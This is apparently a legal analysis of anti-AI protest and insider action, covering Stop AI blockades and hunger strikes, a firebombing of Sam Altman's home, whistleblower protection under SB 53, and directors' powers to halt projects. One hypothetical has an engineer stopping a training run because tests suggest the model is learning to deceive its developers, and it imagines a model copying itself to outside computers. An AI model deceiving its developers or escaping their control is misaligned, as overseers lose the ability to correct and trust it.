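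Between the two arrests, Reichstadter protested lawfully outside Anthropic's headquarters, which the order about OpenAI did not cover. On September 1, 2025, he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance and began a hunger strike. He wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to meet him and call for an end to AI development. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and stopped because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

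The hunger strike attracted national press coverage and inspired another outside Google DeepMind's London office, but neither company responded. Reichstadter credits the blockades with drawing attention "around the world" and with bringing about the subpoena to Sam Altman. The hunger strike suggests that he could get attention without breaking the law, though it seriously harmed his health.

### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

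Sam Kirchner, another founder of Stop AI, was a defendant in the same case as Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. He missed a hearing on November 21, 2025, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day.

The warrant shows only that Kirchner missed a hearing in a misdemeanor case. No court has found that he threatened or hurt anyone, and news reports mention no charge for doing so.

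The allegations began inside Stop AI. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, said that Kirchner had asked for access to the group's money that month and, when refused, hit him in the head several times. Hall also said Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Morgan writes that Kirchner apologized, but the group expelled him. On November 22, Stop AI wrote that members feared he "might procure a weapon" to use against employees of AI companies. City Journal reports that he had wanted the money to buy a weapon.

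OpenAI's staff learned that an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. Someone had called 911 about a man making threats near one of the company's offices, but City Journal could not establish that it was Kirchner. The police warned that he might be armed and dangerous. Callers told them he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to San Francisco Standard reporting relayed by Techdirt.

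These warnings may not be independent. A Stop AI member had called the police as a precaution, and the group says it notified the security staff of major AI companies but knew of no specific threat. The police and OpenAI had good reason to act on such a warning, but the lockdown does not prove that Kirchner planned an attack.

Nobody knows whether he is hiding or even alive, although Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He’s Armed* describes him as hiding from the police. He left his laptop and phone behind and his door unlocked, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone. Friends told Morgan he had been under great stress and preoccupied with the thought that AI might harm his sister. He was still missing in July 2026, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

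If Kirchner reappears, the police can arrest him on the warrant, and prosecutors can charge him with another misdemeanor if he missed the hearing deliberately. Making criminal threats carries up to three years in prison under California law, but the speaker must threaten to kill or seriously injure someone, mean the words as a threat, and cause the target lasting and reasonable fear. The threat must also be specific and convey an immediate prospect that he will carry it out. A threat to shoot named employees could meet that test, but telling a friend that nonviolence has failed does not.

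### The Golden Gate Bridge trial

A larger blockade can lead to much heavier charges, even for someone who has never joined one before. On April 15, 2024, protesters against the war in Gaza stopped their cars on the Golden Gate Bridge, linked their arms through pipes and blocked traffic into San Francisco for four hours. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins, whose office later prosecuted Kaufmyn, charged 26 people. Eighteen faced only misdemeanors, and their cases ended in dismissal or diversion, a program that lets a defendant avoid a conviction. A judge dismissed one of the eight felony cases, and the other seven defendants went to trial together, according to Mission Local (2026).

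On July 2, 2026, the jury convicted each of them of at least six misdemeanors, including false imprisonment (unlawfully restricting someone's freedom to move). Prosecutor Angela Roze argued that stopping cars in the middle of the bridge "holds people hostage". A defense lawyer replied that being stuck in traffic is not being held hostage. In 2024, one lawyer had told KQED that charging people with false imprisonment for blocking traffic was "a bit far-fetched". She also noted that 78 protesters who had blocked the Bay Bridge were paying only a small amount of restitution, toward one person's medical bill.

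The jury split 10 to 2 in favor of conviction on the most serious charge, felony conspiracy, and the judge declared a mistrial on that count. In California, an agreement to commit a misdemeanor can itself be a felony once someone takes a step toward carrying it out. Roze pointed out that the protesters had met the night before, assigned roles and looked up legal justifications. Sensible preparation for a peaceful protest can therefore be used as evidence of a felony.

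Roze accepted that the protesters' motive may have been to get legislators' attention, but said their intent was to stop traffic. The defense answered that "the message is their intent", and that the protesters had not acted with the malice required to break the law against obstructing a road. The judge let the jurors hear a good deal about Gaza, and they still convicted the protesters.

Before the verdict, six defendants faced up to 14 years and the seventh up to 15. The convictions carry up to five years in county jail for six of them and five and a half for the other, according to KTVU's *San Francisco 'Golden Gate 26' protesters guilty on misdemeanors*. The judge scheduled sentencing for August 21, 2026, and prosecutors planned to retry the deadlocked charges.

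The jury also deadlocked on trespassing to interfere with a business, with 11 jurors voting to acquit. Another San Francisco jury had convicted Kaufmyn of a similar charge a few weeks earlier, perhaps because the charge fits chaining an office door better than protesting on a public bridge. False imprisonment would have been a weak charge against her because OpenAI's offices were closed on the day of her protest. Prosecutors could add that charge if protesters locked employees inside, and a planning meeting could support a conspiracy charge.

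### Prison terms in England

English judges have punished blockades, including some that were only planned, with much longer sentences than Kaufmyn's. In August 2024, police stopped four supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil on their way to Manchester Airport, where they planned to cut through the fence and attach themselves to a taxiway. A jury convicted them of conspiring to intentionally cause a public nuisance, which carries up to ten years in prison.

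When sentencing the defendants in *R v Daniel Knorr, Indigo Rumbelow, Margaret Reid, Ellah Ward* (MacAdam, 2025), Judge MacAdam considered the harm they had intended, which he thought was to disrupt the airport for at least several hours in the holiday season. He started at 48 months for each defendant and took off 12 because the plan had failed. After further reductions, Rumbelow received 30 months, Knorr 24, and Reid and Ward 18 each. Each would serve no more than half of the sentence in prison.

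The judge accepted that all four had acted out of conscience and reduced their sentences for it. But they had previous convictions and had been on bail, which counted against them. Rumbelow and Ward were under police orders to stay at least a kilometer from any airfield. Knorr had cut off a GPS tag he was wearing because of an earlier case. Like Reichstadter, they were already under restrictions from one protest when police arrested them for the next.

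MacAdam also criticized them for using the trial to publicize their cause. He contrasted them with people in the "long and honourable tradition" of civil disobedience who admit breaking the law and accept the punishment. He did not lengthen their sentences because they went to trial, but said that guilty pleas would have shortened them considerably. Stop AI's defendants also went to court to raise awareness, and they readily admitted that they had blocked OpenAI's doors. The judge's criticism seems too harsh for a defendant who sincerely believes that the law excuses what she did, because a guilty plea would give up that argument.

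Protesters in England can also go to prison without a jury trial. A company or public authority can obtain a civil injunction against blockades. Anyone who knowingly breaches it is in contempt of court, and a judge can jail them for up to two years. In November 2021 the High Court jailed nine members of Insulate Britain, another climate group, for three to six months for breaching an injunction that protected the M25 motorway around London.

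In June 2026 an English judge sentenced four activists as terrorists over a protest at a factory owned by the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, according to Mondoweiss' *In landmark case, UK judge sentences pro-Palestine activists as terrorists* (2026). The British definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property meant to influence the government for a political cause. An activist who wrecked equipment in a data center to force Parliament to ban superintelligence could meet this definition.

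### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the most serious American case, prosecutors allege an attempt to kill. They say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home early on April 10, 2026, and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, they allege, he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he wanted to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. No one was hurt.

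*Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder* (Gold, 2026) reports that the state charged the suspect with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. He could receive 19 years to life in prison, according to HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm (a term that covers some incendiary devices), which carries up to 10 years, and with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which normally carries up to 20. The state and federal governments can both try him for the same acts.

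Moreno-Gama cited AI risk, according to the federal complaint. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* and Gold reported that he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. The attack led to questions about Stop AI and about PauseAI, a group that forbids its members to break the law. A few days later, Stop AI wrote on X that it had removed Reichstadter and Kirchner, according to Fortune (2026).

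Moreno-Gama's reasons are likely to hurt him in court. Attempted murder requires intent to kill. A defense lawyer could argue that a fire at a gate does not show that intent, but prosecutors can point to what he wrote about killing Altman. Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Federal law has no separate crime of domestic terrorism, but a judge who finds that a defendant tried to coerce the government can impose a much longer sentence.

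Believing that AI will kill everyone does not justify such an attack. A person may use force to defend others only against an imminent attack, and running an AI company is not one. The necessity defense is also poorly suited to a crime that endangers people's lives.

At a hearing in April, a judge ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released, and his lawyers said he had been having a mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In California, jurors may consider a mental disorder when they decide whether a defendant actually intended to kill. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. On July 8, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing,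 ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported.

Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, but it was unclear whether the shot was related to Altman, according to Fortune (2026). In Indianapolis that month, an unknown gunman fired 13 shots at a politician's house and left a note that read "no data centers", Omni reported.

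### Charges and outcomes

The maximum penalties below are for the offenses listed, and the outcomes are the latest reported.

| Act | Likely charge | Maximum penalty | Actual outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger strike outside an office | None, if the protester blocks nothing | None | Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days; no reported charge |
| Chaining an office door | Trespassing, interfering with a business and related misdemeanors | About a year in jail in Kaufmyn's case | Kaufmyn: 14 days in jail and a stay-away order |
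| Returning despite a stay-away order | Disobeying a court order | 6 months in jail | Reichstadter: jailed in December 2025, free by June 2026; result unclear |
| Deliberately missing a court date | Failure to appear | 6 months in jail | Kirchner: bench warrant; still missing in July 2026 |
| Blocking a major bridge | False imprisonment, other misdemeanors and felony conspiracy | 14 or 15 years on all charges | Seven people convicted of misdemeanors in July 2026; mistrial on conspiracy |
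| Planning to block an airport in England | Conspiracy to cause a public nuisance | 10 years in prison | Four people: 18 to 30 months |
| Breaching a civil injunction in England | Contempt of court | 2 years in prison | Nine Insulate Britain members: 3 to 6 months |
| Threatening to kill employees | Criminal threats | 3 years in prison | No reported charge over the alleged threats to OpenAI in November 2025 |
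| Firebombing an executive's home | Attempted murder, attempted arson and federal explosives and firearm charges | Life in prison | Moreno-Gama: pleaded not guilty to the state charges; awaiting a preliminary hearing in July 2026 |

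## Employees and directors who expose or stop a project from inside

An employee of an AI company may know much more about a dangerous project than any outside protester, and an engineer may be able to stop it with a single command. The law gives employees some protection if they report a danger to the right people, much less if they take documents, and hardly any if they stop the work themselves. A company's directors can lawfully halt almost any project, but only by majority vote.

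### Who can report a danger under SB 53

Whistleblower laws usually protect employees who report violations of the law. That leaves out much of what worries AI researchers, because training a dangerous model is mostly legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the demand.

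California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly fills the gap. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act's transparency rules. The employee is protected even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it.

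Under the statute, she must also report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

The definitions, also on FindLaw, are narrow. A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

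LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. It excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. An employee who expects 49 deaths does not meet the law's threshold, and one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may not meet it either.

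Employees outside the covered group have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports a violation of the law to a government agency or a suitable person at the company. SB 53 gives them more violations to report, because it requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An ordinary researcher may therefore be better protected if she reports that her company broke its own framework than if she reports that its next model could kill thousands of people.

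If the company punishes a covered employee for a report, she only has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. She can also ask for an injunction, such as one to get her job back, and the test is much easier to meet than the one in *Winter*. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

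These rules matter because employers rarely admit to retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's section on catastrophic risk probably would not cover her concerns, so she would need to show that she reported a violation of some law.

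The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with billions in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more, since she can recover damages and her legal fees.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. They must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who wrote a report, particularly if few people can use the channel.

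### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

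The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let foreign governments steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the danger breaks no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, and could not sign these rights away in an employment contract, according to Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*.

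### Trade secrets and confidential reports

A whistleblower may need to reveal technical details to show that a model is dangerous, and her employer may call those details trade secrets. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects her from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (Counsel Stack, *United States Code · Title 18*). It also protects her if she includes the secret in a court filing that is sealed from the public.

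Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees in a trade-secret suit against the employee, according to PolicyRisk. Contractors have the immunity too. It does not excuse breaking into files, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists or on social media.

The federal immunity may not cover every report that SB 53 protects. Suppose a member of a safety team gives the California attorney general confidential test results showing that a model can help build a biological weapon, and the company has broken no law. SB 53 forbids the company to fire her for the report. But she did not report a suspected violation of law, so the federal immunity may not protect her from a trade-secret claim. She could argue that SB 53 protects the disclosure from such a claim too, because it bars retaliation and any contract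 that prevents such a report, and a lawsuit over the report would look a lot like retaliation. She would still be safer if she could also identify a law that the company might have broken, and she can show the material to her own lawyer first to find out whether there is one.

### Jacob Coxon's warning without documents

Jacob Coxon, whose parting words about OpenAI and Anthropic came up in Florida's case, avoided most of these problems by publishing no documents. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote on X when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in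 private.

SB 53 would probably not have protected him if Anthropic had fired him for those posts. A pretraining researcher may not be a covered employee, and the law does not protect disclosures to the public. But he had already quit, and an opinion about a company's recklessness is not a trade secret. A broad confidentiality agreement might cover what colleagues told him in private, though suing over such remarks would draw more attention to them. The news reports on his departure mention no legal action.

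The drawback is that outsiders had to take Coxon's word for what he had seen. His warning became more persuasive when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A court could get more detail by ordering Coxon to testify, since a confidentiality agreement does not generally excuse a witness from answering questions.

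Coxon also asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts into Turkish. He suggested they use their position to demand different conditions. Employees can lawfully make such demands, and can quit if the company refuses.

### Taking information: Xuechen Li and the hidden recorder

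Employees who take information face much faster legal action. In late August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its chatbot, Grok. It alleged that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold $7 million of xAI stock and copied trade secrets. Within a week, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. It barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone who worked for OpenAI, or with its customers, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer order for October 7. It is unclear what she decided.

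xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. When Lin dismissed that suit for the second time, in June 2026, she wrote that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company could get an order against the person it accused of taking files far more easily than it could hold his new employer responsible.

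Reports of the case mention no safety motive, and Li was moving to a competitor. But a judge could issue a similar order against an employee who copied files to prove that a model was dangerous. She would find it hard to justify downloading the company's entire codebase as a report to the authorities. She would be in a stronger position if she took only the files she needed, had permission to open them and gave the copies to a lawyer or an official.

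In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using a device to intercept private conversations. According to the criminal complaint, on September 30 OpenAI's staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI says the company put a camera in the room, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that security staff also found a similar recorder in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identification.

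OpenAI fired the employee and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with the recordings. The reports mention no claim that he was acting out of concern for safety. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

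A safety motive would not have made such a recording legal. Federal law forbids secretly recording a private conversation unless at least one participant agrees, and a violation carries up to five years in prison. An employee who records a meeting she attends may satisfy the federal rule, but California generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Without that consent, she can still take notes.

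### An engineer who stops a training run

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco monitors a training run and has permission to start and stop jobs on the computers. She sees test results that convince her the model is learning to deceive its developers, so she asks her manager to pause the run. He tells her to let it continue, but she stops it anyway.

The company can generally fire her, because most employees in California work "at will" and can lose their jobs for any lawful reason. She would have a claim if the company fired her for refusing to take part in something illegal. If the run violated the company's published safety framework, she could have refused to work on it and argued that state law protected the refusal. But she went further than refusing, because she kept the company from assigning someone else to the run.

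If an employee reports a concern to her manager and then stops a run against instructions, whistleblower law protects the report, provided she qualifies, but it doesn't protect her for stopping the run. SB 53 covers disclosures and has no provision for halting work. Stopping the run may also have weakened her protection for the report, because the company can argue, with good evidence, that it would have fired her for disobeying an instruction whatever she had reported.

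The company could also sue her for damages, claiming breach of contract, breach of her duty of loyalty, or interference with its computers. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected an interference claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff, because his messages had not damaged the computers or impaired their operation. The engineer's command, however, did impair the operation of the company's computers, at least for a while.

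The company's loss depends on whether the employee paused the training run or destroyed it. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Training programs regularly save their progress, so if the company restarts from the last saved copy after six hours, the idle chips will have cost it $1.2 million. If she deleted the saved copies from a month of training, repeating the training would cost $144 million and take another month.

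The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the most serious threat to an employee who stops a project from inside. Her valid access helps her with one part of the act, the rule against exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money did not break this rule, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper purpose did not matter.

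But another part of the act punishes anyone who intentionally causes damage without authorization by sending a command. Damage includes any impairment of the availability of data, a program or a system, and stopping a program arguably makes it unavailable. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's backups and other files before quitting. He argued that he had full access to the system and that deleting files was part of his job. The court held that his permission to use the system, and even to delete files routinely, did not authorize him to do that damage.

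The maximum sentence is ten years if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. If a court counts idle time as a loss, the losses from the idle chips would reach that amount in 90 seconds at $200,000 an hour. The company can also sue under the same act.

The engineer has better arguments than Thomas did. She can argue that pausing the run did not damage it, since the company could resume it immediately, and that stopping jobs was an ordinary part of her work. Her main difficulty is claiming authorization for something her manager had just told her not to do. California's computer-crime law exempts acts within the scope of lawful employment, which it defines as acts reasonably necessary to perform a work assignment. She might meet that test if her assignment was to keep the run safe, but probably not if it was to keep the run going.

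The necessity defense fits her better than it fitted Wynd Kaufmyn, because she can identify the model she feared and her command stopped it. The defense would be strongest if the model was copying itself to outside computers when she acted. If she only expected the finished model to be dangerous months later, the prosecutor would ask why she did not first use the anonymous channel or call the attorney general. She could reply that neither would have paused the run that day. But her colleagues could restart the run within the hour, so she might have prevented very little.

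Necessity can also defeat a claim for damages. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a man's house blown up to stop the fire from spreading. The owner sued him for the value of the goods inside, and in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) the California Supreme Court ruled that Geary owed nothing. A modern court could apply the same principle to an engineer who stopped an AI model to protect the public. The fire was undisputed, however, and the engineer would have to convince the court that the model posed an equally real danger.

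### When company policy authorizes the stop

The engineer would be in a stronger legal position if the company had told her in advance that she could stop the run. Suppose its written policy let the engineer on duty pause any run in which tests showed signs of deception, and allowed a restart only after the safety team had reviewed the results. She would then have authorization to pause the run, so the computer-crime charges would fail if she did nothing more, and she would not have broken her contract. If the company fired her, it would have trouble claiming that she had disobeyed it.

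If the policy was part of the safety framework the company published under SB 53, a manager who overrode it might also put the company in breach of the act. Any employee could report that to the attorney general and be protected against retaliation.

If the policy let a manager overrule her, his instruction would end her authority to act. If it covered "unsafe" runs without defining the term, she and the company could disagree about whether this run qualified. Authority to pause a run would not include authority to delete the model.

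Federal rules already require offshore oil operators to have procedures that let workers stop imminently dangerous work without fear of reprisal. SB 53 does not require AI companies to have such procedures, although a company can adopt them voluntarily. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was the company's decision, so no employee had to risk her job to bring it about.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

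Directors, unlike employees, can order a company to stop a project. The best-known attempt by an AI company's directors to use their power was to remove its chief executive, not to stop a model. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit controlled the business in which Microsoft and others had invested.

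Three days later, Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Their case would have been weak because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AI benefits humanity. The investors had put their money into a subsidiary whose operating agreement stated that the mission came before profit and that they should think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told OpenAI's executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. An investor might have sued for breach of contract, but the board had never promised to keep Altman.

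No investor is known to have sued over Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive. The board reinstated him because more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal, which people often describe as a failed attempt to slow down AI for safety's sake, is therefore weak evidence about how investors or courts would react if a board halted a model it considered dangerous. It does show that directors may be unable to carry out a decision they have the legal power to make.

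### When directors can halt a profitable project

Many American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law governs their directors wherever the offices are. Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors made an informed decision in good faith and honestly believed it served the company. A stockholder who sues must overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If she can't, the judge won't consider whether the decision was wise.

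If a board halted a model that would have earned $10 billion, the business judgment rule would almost certainly protect the directors if they had read the test results, questioned the engineers and considered milder measures. It might not protect them if they had voted after a brief phone call. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing the agreement. Most Delaware companies have since adopted charter provisions that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

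The directors of an ordinary corporation can justify the halt to stockholders by saying that a disaster would expose the company to ruinous lawsuits. They would be on weaker legal ground if they said that the halt would hurt stockholders but was right for humanity. In *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defense that the controlling owners of Craigslist had adopted to protect the site's public-service culture. He held that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot openly pursue a policy of not maximizing its value for stockholders.

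Directors of a public benefit corporation, the form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, have more freedom. Delaware law requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. They satisfy that duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". So they can stop a model because it might kill people who aren't stockholders. A director with a large investment in a rival would have a conflict of interest and could lose this protection.

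Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion in shares. If the company's stock trades on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so going public would make such a suit much easier to bring. Customers and business partners could still sue if the halt broke a contract with them.

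Members of the public cannot use this law to demand a halt, because the directors owe them no enforceable duty. Stockholders could sue if the directors ignored a danger and the company was harmed as a result. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. These claims are hard to win, and judges distinguish between ignoring legal duties and taking business risks. But SB 53 gives AI companies legal duties concerning catastrophic risk, and directors who receive employees' warnings every quarter cannot easily claim they did not know about the danger.

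Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. A safety committee can halt the release of a model. That power is narrower than a power to stop training, and it might not cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

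A single director cannot halt an AI project on her own. She can inspect the company's records, try to persuade her colleagues, vote and resign, but if she tells engineers to shut down a run without the board's approval, they have no duty to obey her.

Stockholders who dislike a halt can usually replace the directors instead of suing them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited that option. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and a trust whose members own no stock has the power to choose most of Anthropic's board. These arrangements make it harder for investors to reverse a halt, but the engineers could still leave and continue the work elsewhere.
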